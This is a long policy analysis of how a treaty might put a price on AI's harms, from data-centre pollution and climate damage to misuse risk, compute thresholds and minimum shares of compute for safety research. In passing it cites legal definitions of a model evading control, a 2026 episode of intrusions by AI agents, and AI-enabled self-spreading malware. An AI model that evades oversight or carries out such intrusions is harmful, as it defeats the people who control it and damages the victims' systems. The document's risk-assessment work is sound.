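PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and other overheads. The load factor is the share of capacity in use. Muller assumes 55 percent, following guidance from the company that supplied the data. At that load factor, a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of equipment and a PUE of 1.2 uses about 578,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. At 75 percent, it would use about 788,000 MWh. Muller's estimate of the damage from all American data centres in 2025 would rise in the same proportion, from $24.6 billion to $33.6 billion, so uncertainty about the load factor could change the estimate by $9 billion.

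### From electricity to warming

A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876,000 MWh. If its grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, which is close to the average that Muller's totals imply, the centre causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions. At $190 of damage per tonne, the harm is about $67 million. On a grid that runs mostly on nuclear or hydroelectric power and emits 0.05 tonnes per MWh, the harm is about $8 million. Two developers could therefore run the same chips for the same hours, and one could cause eight times as much climate damage as the other.

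That comparison uses the average emissions of each centre's grid, as Muller does. But if dams and nuclear plants are already running at full output, a new data centre takes clean power that other customers would have used, and a gas plant may then burn more fuel to supply them. The extra emissions could be close to 0.4 tonnes per MWh on both grids, and the eightfold difference would disappear. A treaty that measures harm against a baseline needs a figure for the extra emissions. Officials can calculate the average from published data, but estimating the extra emissions requires a model of which plants would have run without the centre.

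### Where the $190 comes from

The $190 is the central estimate of the *social cost of carbon* in a 2023 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does worldwide over the next few centuries, including deaths from heat, lost harvests and flooding.

Much of the dispute is about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 2 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. At 3 percent it counts as $5, and at 7 percent as 12 cents. The EPA estimated the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $340 using a rate of 1.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $120 at 2.5 percent. Climate science offers little guidance on which rate is right, since the choice depends partly on how much people owe to later generations.

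Governments also disagree about whose losses count. President Trump's first administration counted only damage within the United States and used higher discount rates, which gave values between about $1 and $7 a tonne. His second administration disbanded the group of agencies that had set a common figure. Leaving out damage abroad may be defensible when a country writes rules for itself, but it makes little sense in a treaty, because each party would ignore the harm it does to the others. Britain avoids the disagreement by basing its value on the cost of meeting its own climate targets, about £260 a tonne for 2025, much as the acid rain negotiators relied on critical loads.

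This choice affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. When Muller replaces $190 with an earlier American estimate of about $50, the total damage from data centres falls from $24.6 billion to $9.9 billion.

### From emissions to illness

Burning coal and gas also produces fine particles, and gases that turn into particles or ozone in the air. Muller estimates the deaths that particles cause in a county as

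deaths = P · m · (1 − e^(−β·Δ))

where P is the number of people, m is their normal yearly death rate, Δ is the increase in particles and β is the extra risk per unit of particles. The increases are tiny. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, estimate that data centres add 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms per cubic metre to the yearly average in the affected regions. Suppose a city of a million people, in which 1 percent die each year, breathes an extra 0.05 micrograms, and that 10 micrograms would raise the death rate by 6 percent. The formula gives about three extra deaths a year. Muller values each at $10 million, the figure the EPA used to prefer, which is based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. The city's loss is therefore about $30 million, although no doctor could say which three people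 died of it.

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known estimate, produced with COBRA, a screening model published by the EPA. A user enters a change in emissions, and COBRA uses a table of how pollution spreads from place to place, much like the one in RAINS, to estimate how much pollution people in each county breathe. It then calculates the extra deaths, asthma symptoms, hospital visits and lost workdays, and assigns each a monetary value.

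| American data centres | Electricity | Deaths | Health cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, low growth | 325 TWh | 705 | $11.7 billion |
| 2028, high growth | 580 TWh | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

The first version of the paper estimated that the health cost could exceed $20 billion a year in 2030, twice the damage from coal-based steelmaking. The latest version, retitled *Health-Informed Computing*, has a calmer tone. It projects that the cost could reach $20 billion earlier, in 2028, but only under high growth, and it describes the 2023 burden as relatively low nationally. Data centres accounted for about 1.3 percent of the health damage from burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings.

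The blogger Andy Masley argues in *a crash course on us air pollution* that the paper can easily leave readers thinking the national harm is much worse than it is. By his figures, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so the 433 deaths would be roughly half a percent of the total. He accepts that data centres can do serious harm locally, citing the gas turbines that xAI ran near already polluted neighbourhoods in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* estimates that turbines at a Memphis AI data centre could cause $160 million a year in health damage. That is nearly a third of what Han and colleagues estimate for the backup generators of all American data centres in 2023.

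The backup generators are the weakest part of Han's estimate. These diesel generators run mainly during tests and power cuts, and the researchers knew their permitted emissions but not their actual emissions. They assumed generators emit 10 percent of the permitted amount, which gives $220 million to $300 million a year for Virginia alone. At 5 percent, the figure would be half as large. Since generators account for only 8 percent of the national total, an error here would matter more for local estimates than for an international agreement. COBRA's baseline also reflects regulations as of May 2018, and Han and colleagues call their results a first-order approximation.

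Other models give different but broadly similar estimates. Chen and colleagues simulated how the grid would respond to data centres' demand and used a more detailed model of atmospheric chemistry. They attribute 650 deaths in 2023 to grid electricity, compared with Han and colleagues' 401. Ozone accounts for 137 of the 650. Muller estimates air pollution damage at about $18 per MWh, roughly half of Han's figure for grid electricity. Changing only the study used to estimate how deadly particles are (β) raises Muller's total from $4.6 billion to about $10.7 billion, or $43 per MWh. The difference between Muller's and Han's estimates is therefore smaller than the difference that results from epidemiologists' disagreement about β.

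### The same computing in different places

Muller's state totals show how much location matters. For a centre that uses 876,000 MWh a year, they imply the following damage.

| State | Climate, at $190 a tonne | Air pollution | Total | Total with carbon at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | $97 million | $36 million | $133 million | $62 million |
| Virginia | $65 million | $16 million | $81 million | $33 million |
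| Texas | $67 million | $11 million | $78 million | $29 million |
| Oregon | $51 million | $7 million | $58 million | $21 million |

The health damage from a single large training run varies more widely between sites. Han and colleagues estimated the health cost at different sites for a run that needs about 30,000 MWh, roughly what Meta's Llama 3.1 models used. The cost was $0.23 million in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.5 million in Altoona, Iowa, where it exceeded the price of the electricity.

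Countries' electricity sources also affect who would gain from a common rule. The IEA expects coal to supply about half the electricity for AI data centres in China by 2030, gas about 60 percent in the United States, and renewable sources about 70 percent in Europe, according to TRT Haber. Coal plants emit very roughly 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh and gas plants 0.4. On those figures, the fossil fuels behind a 100 MW centre would do about $75 million of climate damage in China and $40 million in the United States. A charge on compute would be the same for both centres, so the United States might prefer a charge on emissions, which China would probably resist.

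Cutting carbon emissions doesn't always reduce the health damage from air pollution, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while particles do more harm upwind of a city. Han and colleagues simulated moving computing work among one technology company's 13 American data centre locations. Moving it to minimise carbon cut emissions by 7 percent but raised health damage by 3 percent. Moving it to minimise health damage cut that damage by 26 percent, from $393 million to $290 million, and slightly reduced the electricity bill. However, this could easily cost more than the $100 million it saves, because the simulation lets every site use up to 50 percent more power than it normally does, and the company would have to keep enough spare chips to use that power.

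### What one request uses

AI companies prefer to report environmental impact per request. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh but did not explain how the company measured it. The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of a 400-token answer (about a page of text).

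| Company | Electricity | Carbon dioxide equivalent | Water | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 ml | Training, water used by power plants |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.32 ml | Method, and what the average covers |
| Mistral | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 ml | Electricity, users' own devices |

The electricity figures are plausible. Epoch AI, a research group with no access to OpenAI's data, had estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT question. The carbon figures are harder to compare. Google credits itself with the clean power it buys under contract, wherever that power enters the grid. If it instead used 0.42 tonnes per MWh, the average for American data centres calculated from Muller's totals, its figure for the same prompt would be about 0.10 grams, more than three times what it reported. Mistral's figures are much higher partly because they cover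 more, including the manufacture of hardware.

The energy used by a typical request is also a poor guide to a company's total consumption, so negotiators should ask for yearly totals. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more than a simple text answer. Suppose a company handles a million simple prompts at 0.24 Wh each, using 240 kWh in total. If customers add just 1,000 agent tasks that each use a thousand times more, the company's consumption doubles, but the median request still uses 0.24 Wh.

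### Water and electricity bills

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that the power plants supplying them consumed about 800 billion. A company that reports only the water entering its own buildings therefore leaves out most of the water consumed to run them. Even the full total is a poor measure of harm, because taking water from a large river in winter does little harm, while taking the same amount from a small town's supply on the hottest day of a drought may require a new pipeline.

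The evidence on electricity prices is mixed. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power plants for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. However, another Berkeley study found that American states with faster growth in demand had generally seen smaller price rises in the preceding years, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. The IEA reconciles these findings by distinguishing grids with spare capacity from those without it. Data centres are especially hard to accommodate on a grid with little spare capacity, because they can be built faster than power plants and their operators often request larger connections than they use at first.

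Higher electricity bills should also be counted separately from illness and warming. If a household pays $100 more and a power company earns $100 more, the household has lost money but the country as a whole has not. Adding the $100 to the health damage would exaggerate the total harm, though the household's loss could still be a good reason to compensate it.

### Whose pollution it is

Most of these totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs, run banks and mine cryptocurrency. Muller assumes that AI accounts for 15 percent of the electricity, which makes its share of the damage $3.7 billion. The 15 percent comes from a review published in 2025 and is probably out of date, because AI centres are growing so fast. Cryptocurrency mines cause about a quarter of the damage, or some $6 billion, from only 121 sites. Assuming that AI raises American output by 0.5 percent,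 Muller calculates that the damage from AI would equal 2.4 percent of the gain, but the people who breathe the particles may not be the ones who benefit.

Even when a data centre runs only AI, several parties can claim that someone else is responsible for its pollution. Suppose a cloud company owns the 100 MW centre that causes $67 million of climate damage. A developer in another country rents 60 percent of the chips, and smaller tenants use the rest.

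| Who answers for the damage | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The host country | It carries all $67 million | It also answers for models that foreigners use |
| The owner | The cloud company carries all $67 million | It may not know or control what its tenants run |
| The tenants | The developer carries $40 million, the others $27 million | Somebody has to meter each tenant and divide up the idle chips |
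| The users' countries | Each carries a share in proportion to its use | A model in training has no users yet |

If the owner and the tenants both report the damage, the total comes to $134 million, twice the actual amount. If each leaves the reporting to the other, the damage isn't counted at all. Assigning the damage to the tenants seems best for a treaty about AI developers, because tenants decide how much computing to do and can often choose where to do it. The owner would still need to supply the meter readings.

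Air pollution from data centres also harms neighbouring places. Han and colleagues estimate that Virginia's backup generators cost Montgomery County, Maryland, nearly $20 million a year, and cost Loudoun County, where many of them stand, about $5 million. West Virginia's coal plants also supply electricity to data centres in Virginia, and several West Virginian counties are among the worst affected per household. Chen and colleagues find the same mismatch across the country between the places that host data centres and the places where people die from the pollution. Tax revenue from the centres goes mainly to the places that host them, and a host country could similarly collect the taxes while some of the pollution reached its neighbour.

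### What companies have to disclose

The European Union has the most detailed reporting rules, but they reveal little about individual companies. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each site's energy, water, waste heat and renewable power to a European database. Under the rules adopted in 2024, the European Commission publishes combined totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The reports don't separate AI from other computing. Energy figures reported under the AI Act are also confidential, and they cover a model's training but not its use by customers.

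A California law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The first reports, due in 2026, cover emissions from a company's own operations and the electricity it buys. Companies must add their suppliers' emissions a year later. A developer that rents all its chips could report very little at first, because the usual accounting standard assigns the electricity to whichever company runs the building. The law covers only greenhouse gases. Business Report's *Former EPA officials warn of health risks from US data center surge* notes that technology companies tend to say less about local air pollution, which is harder to offset.

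Companies' voluntary disclosures vary in detail. When Han and colleagues compared two large technology companies, one disclosed the electricity used at each of its own sites, but the other gave only a total for North America. The researchers had to divide that total evenly among the sites, which could hide a tenfold difference in health damage between them. They also left out the sites that both companies lease, because the locations are secret.

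Han and colleagues recommend adding air pollutants to existing energy reports, because an estimate mostly requires a site's location, its electricity use and the fuel it burns. A treaty body would also need each tenant's share. With those figures it could run COBRA or a similar model itself, without knowing what the chips were computing. Developers might object, because a competitor who saw a rented site's electricity use could estimate how many chips were running there.

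## Misuse and loss of control as harms linked to compute

The chance that somebody misuses an AI model, or that its developer loses control of it, does not rise with compute as predictably as a data centre's pollution rises with its electricity use. Lawmakers still use the number of arithmetic operations in training to decide which models to regulate, because models trained with more operations have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage.

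### Where the laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text of 27 July 2026, also lets the Commission designate models below that threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

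Three American states set the compute threshold in their frontier AI laws at 10²⁶ operations. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If, for illustration, a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million and 10²⁵ about $17 million. The first version of New York's law also required a model's compute to cost more than $100 million, but lawmakers dropped that condition in March 2026.

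The state laws also set a minimum size for the harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording. New York originally set its threshold at 100 people, then adopted California's 50.

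The definition doesn't quantify "material", so a developer can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 billion loss counts. It does set a kind of baseline by excluding information that people could get from other public sources. It also excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, an exception China would be unlikely to accept in a treaty without a similar one for itself.

### Why the line drifts

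Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Across the plausible range, that fall would take between about seventeen months and almost four years. The estimate describes general performance in the past, and the compute needed for dangerous skills could fall faster or more slowly.

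At the same time, developers are using more compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover many models no longer near the frontier and miss newer ones that can do everything the first regulated models could.

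Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. Suppose two companies train identical models just below the threshold. One gives its model a few seconds per question, and the other runs a thousand copies on the same problem for days. The second company's system could be far more dangerous, but the law treats the two alike. California and Illinois count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but not ordinary use.

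Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. If the original took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the copy takes 10²⁴, the copy uses one hundredth of the American threshold. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended version does not. The European guidelines treat a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger one qualified, but this classification alone does not create a presumption that the variant poses a systemic risk.

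Lawmakers expected compute thresholds to need updating. The Commission must amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, though the figure was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Neither can correct both errors by changing the threshold, because a lower one covers more of the efficient models and also more small developers, while a higher one covers fewer of both. This trade-off is acceptable if the threshold only determines which models inspectors examine, but not if a treaty uses compute to measure the harm itself.

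### From a test score to an expected loss

For repeated misuse, analysts can split expected harm into parts:

expected yearly harm = N · f · p · H

where N is the number of attackers, f the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the damage from a success. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten cyberattacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 8 percent, it becomes $240 million. AI is responsible for only $140 million of that, since the rest would have happened anyway.

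*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks that SaferAI, a research organisation, built along these lines. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI. Human experts and language models then estimated how each part of that risk would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on tests of hacking skill. Finally, the researchers drew random values from the resulting ranges to get a distribution of losses. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of the method, identifies reliance on just two hacking benchmarks as its main limitation. Some experts objected that the test task they saw had little to do with the attack stage they had to judge.

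For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI asked experts about a narrower danger, AI that enables self-spreading malicious programs. Their median estimate of yearly damage was two to five times higher, at tens of billions of dollars, if the capability became widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most. A treaty body could therefore have a rough estimate of the harm without knowing which rule would reduce it.

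### A biological attack, step by step

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how likely an individual or very small group is to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its main scenario assumes AI that enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that helps produce attack plans experts judge satisfactory. The central estimates for those graduates are as follows.

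| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the model | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 1 percent | 11 percent |
| Number able to do so | 200,000 | 2.2 million |
| Chance that an able graduate tries in a given year | 0.03 in a million | 0.06 in a million |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.006 | 0.13 |

Righetti repeats this calculation for 150,000 people with laboratory doctorates in biology and 200 million others. AI roughly doubles the expected number of attempts by the biologists, whose advantage comes mostly from their training, but multiplies the number by the graduates more than twentyfold. He then assumes the authorities would stop between a third and two thirds of plotters, depending on the group. About a fifth of the remaining attacks would cause an epidemic, which would kill perhaps 2.5 million people (range 100,000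 to 10 million).

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year | 90 percent range for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without AI help | 0.15 percent | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Righetti, with AI help | 1.0 percent | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Reviewers, without AI help | 0.1 percent | 2,000 | 100 to 68,000 |
| Reviewers, with AI help | 0.6 percent | 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 |

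Multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths. This is almost twice Righetti's figure, presumably because he simulated whole ranges instead of multiplying central values. The reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), had read his report before giving their own numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

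The ranges are very wide, but the sevenfold rise is probably more reliable than either total, because the unknown death toll of an epidemic raises or lowers both totals together. The figures also assume no further safeguards, and they apply to AI that meets the two tests, which somebody has to check in a laboratory.

### What the laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Righetti was one of its senior authors. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic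 sequence, using a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on several individual tasks, particularly growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without it. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

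After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

These results apply the first interval to Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths without AI and leave everything else unchanged. The last column values each death at $10 million, as Muller does for pollution.

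| Effect of AI on success | Expected deaths per year | Change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 1,480 | 520 fewer | $5 billion less harm |
| 1.42 times | 2,840 | 840 more | $8 billion more harm |
| 2.62 times | 5,240 | 3,240 more | $32 billion more harm |

A negotiator could therefore cite the same trial to claim that AI prevents $5 billion of harm a year or that it causes $32 billion. The claim that AI prevents harm is much less plausible. Bad advice can waste a novice's time, but a would-be attacker who noticed this could go back to YouTube. In the statistical model, the chance that AI helps novices is also about 86 percent.

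The trial doesn't fully settle whether the AI of 2025 met Righetti's first test, either. That test requires an increase of ten percentage points. The top of the interval would add less than two points if 1 percent of graduates could make a virus without AI, as he assumes, but almost eleven if the right starting point is the 6.6 percent seen in the trial. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many real attackers, but newer models or more practised users could do better.

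### Pricing the intrusions of 2026

Losses from the 2026 intrusions by AI agents should eventually provide real data for checking these models. It is unclear whether anyone has estimated the cost of the damage. A proper estimate would include the victims' spending on investigation and repair, their lost business, and any harm to people whose data the agents accessed. It should exclude what the developers lost by pausing their own training, because that is a safety cost and would otherwise be counted twice.

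Even a complete count of the victim's losses would understate the expected harm from a near miss. Suppose an intrusion by AI agents costs $5 million to clean up, but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading to systems where it would have done $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is about $25 million per intrusion, but the victim's accounts include only the $5 million cleanup.

Statistics on cybercrime cover more cases but don't isolate AI's contribution. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 to forecast that figure for 2031. Their median forecast was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is one estimate of the losses that faster AI progress would add that year, though it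 depends on victims reporting their losses as they do now.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The same panel gave probabilities for a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

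These figures are medians, so they don't show how much individual experts disagree. An earlier survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers had a median of 5 or 10 percent for existential risk, depending on the question's wording, and an average above 10 percent, so some respondents must have given much higher figures. The forecasters behind Gan's models assume 75 percent for development at full speed. Some of this spread comes from different definitions and time periods, but much of it is disagreement about the risk itself.

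The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, although biological misuse has some of the most detailed risk models.

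If negotiators added all the harms together, catastrophe would account for almost the whole total. The total would therefore depend mainly on the probability of catastrophe, which is the least certain number in the calculation. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill about 820 million people. A 2 percent chance of that is 16 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance is 82 million. Spread over the rest of the century, that is roughly 220,000 or 1.1 million deaths a year, compared with 14,000 in Righetti's scenario and some hundreds from the air pollution of American data centres.

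### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turns such a probability into a budget. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that society should spend depends on what the money achieves. Jones gives an approximation for the best share of GDP to spend each year:

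s ≈ φ · δ · V − 1 / (ξ · T)

Here δ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of income. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline, δ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, V is about 120 and T is ten. The first term is then 0.6 and the second 0.2, which gives 40 percent of GDP. The approximation fails for shares that large, and solving the full model gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

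| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Risk of 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 percent |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. One percent of U.S. GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, several hundred times what Anthropic appears to spend on compute for safety research.

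The amount of spending that Jones's model justifies depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The panel put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent for 2030 under rapid progress. If that catastrophe killed everyone, the model's baseline would justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP to reduce the risk. If it killed a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of death would be 0.1 percent, and the model would justify no spending.

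Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The bigger unknown is ξ, in effect a cost function for the whole economy. Jones had to assume a range from zero to 0.99 for it because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of spending removes. He also takes AI development as given, so his model doesn't cover slowing it down. In earlier work he found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces deaths from other causes, and a party that expects such benefits would count a delay as a harm.

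### Whether these numbers belong in a negotiation

One reason to use quantitative risk models is that negotiators have to judge risk anyway. A government that accepts a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has decided that the danger below it is tolerable, whether or not it writes down a probability. Righetti argues that a quantitative model shows which premises experts disagree about. Two governments might find, for example, that they agree on how much AI helps a novice but not on how many people would attempt an attack. They could then ask their intelligence services about that question.

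Rough numbers are also enough for some decisions, so negotiators who disagree about the risk could still agree on misuse filters. Anthropic's newer filter would cost it about $48 million a year at early-2026 traffic. If ten developers each paid that much, the filters would need to prevent 48 expected deaths a year to be worth the money at $10 million a death. If AI reached Righetti's thresholds, it would add about 12,000 expected deaths by his central estimate, or about 1,000 if both totals were at the bottom of their ranges. The filters would have to prevent 0.4 percent of these deaths in the first case and 5 percent in the second, so they look worthwhile in both. A pause that cost $50 billion would have to prevent 5,000 deaths, which is possible only in the first case.

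These models depend on expert judgment, which has a poor record here. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual rates were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Righetti himself notes that experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. A government could easily find a qualified expert to support whatever number suited it, and nobody could check that number against physical measurements, as they can with HFC-23 in the air.

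People also drop the ranges when they quote estimates. In GovAI's website summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, at a cost of $120 billion. In the report itself, it rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, at about $100 billion. Either set would be a reasonable starting point for a discussion, but if a treaty based payments on one of them, the choice of document would change those payments by billions of dollars.

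The objections are strongest against using the numbers to set payments, because developers paid for each expected death they avoided would exaggerate the original danger. Using the numbers to trigger safeguards is safer. The parties could agree in advance that if a trial finds that a new model raises novices' success rate by ten percentage points, every developer with a comparable model must add specified safeguards. They would still argue about the threshold, but before knowing whose model would be the first to reach it. The trial would have to be much larger and faster than the one in 2025.

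## A minimum share of compute for safety research

Several proposals would require developers to devote a minimum share of their money or compute to safety research. Negotiators might agree on such a share even if they can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe. An auditor could check it without estimating any harm or guessing what a developer would have done otherwise. But nobody knows how much a given share would improve safety, and the chips would have to be taken from other uses.

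### The proposals

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It does not appear to have published how much of that compute the work received. Because the pledge covered a fixed stock of compute, its share of the total shrinks as the developer acquires more. If a developer's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of today's stock is 10 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after four.

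Gan also cites a 2024 article in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D spending. The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. It would require American developers to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. The group spent most of a week on its proposals and calls them tentative, but it thinks broadly similar rules would suit an international agreement.

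These percentages are shares of different totals. The table applies the last two to Gan's reference developer. It treats the R&D budget as compute and counts the whole third as safety.

| | Customers | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 45 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| A third of R&D | 45 percent | 37 percent | 18 percent |
| AI Futures Project's floors | 70 percent | 5 percent | 25 percent |

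In the last row, customers gain compute and capability research loses nine tenths of its share, so the main effect of the floors is to slow that research. Gan's takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan's formula for research speed implies that it would last about 33 months under the floors. The AI Futures Project expects the safety work to advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research would, which would shorten the period to about 28 months. Gan allows a delay of at most a year, roughly the time China would need to catch up if American development stopped. The floors would meet that limit only if some of the safety work also advanced capability, since the delay would be about 10 months with that contribution and 15 months without it.

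Developers would publish the results, and most of the code, of everything they ran on the safety compute, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used these chips to improve its product would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But developers might keep their best code out of the experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the findings less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of 5 percent, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities, and raise the minimum once the publication rules worked.

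The customer share also needs restrictions, because a developer could sell computing time to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data.

### Whether an equal share is an equal burden

Like the uniform sulphur cut of 1985, a minimum share is easy to state and looks fair. It treats early movers better, because a developer that already meets the minimum has nothing more to do, whereas the sulphur treaty gave no credit for cuts made before its base year.

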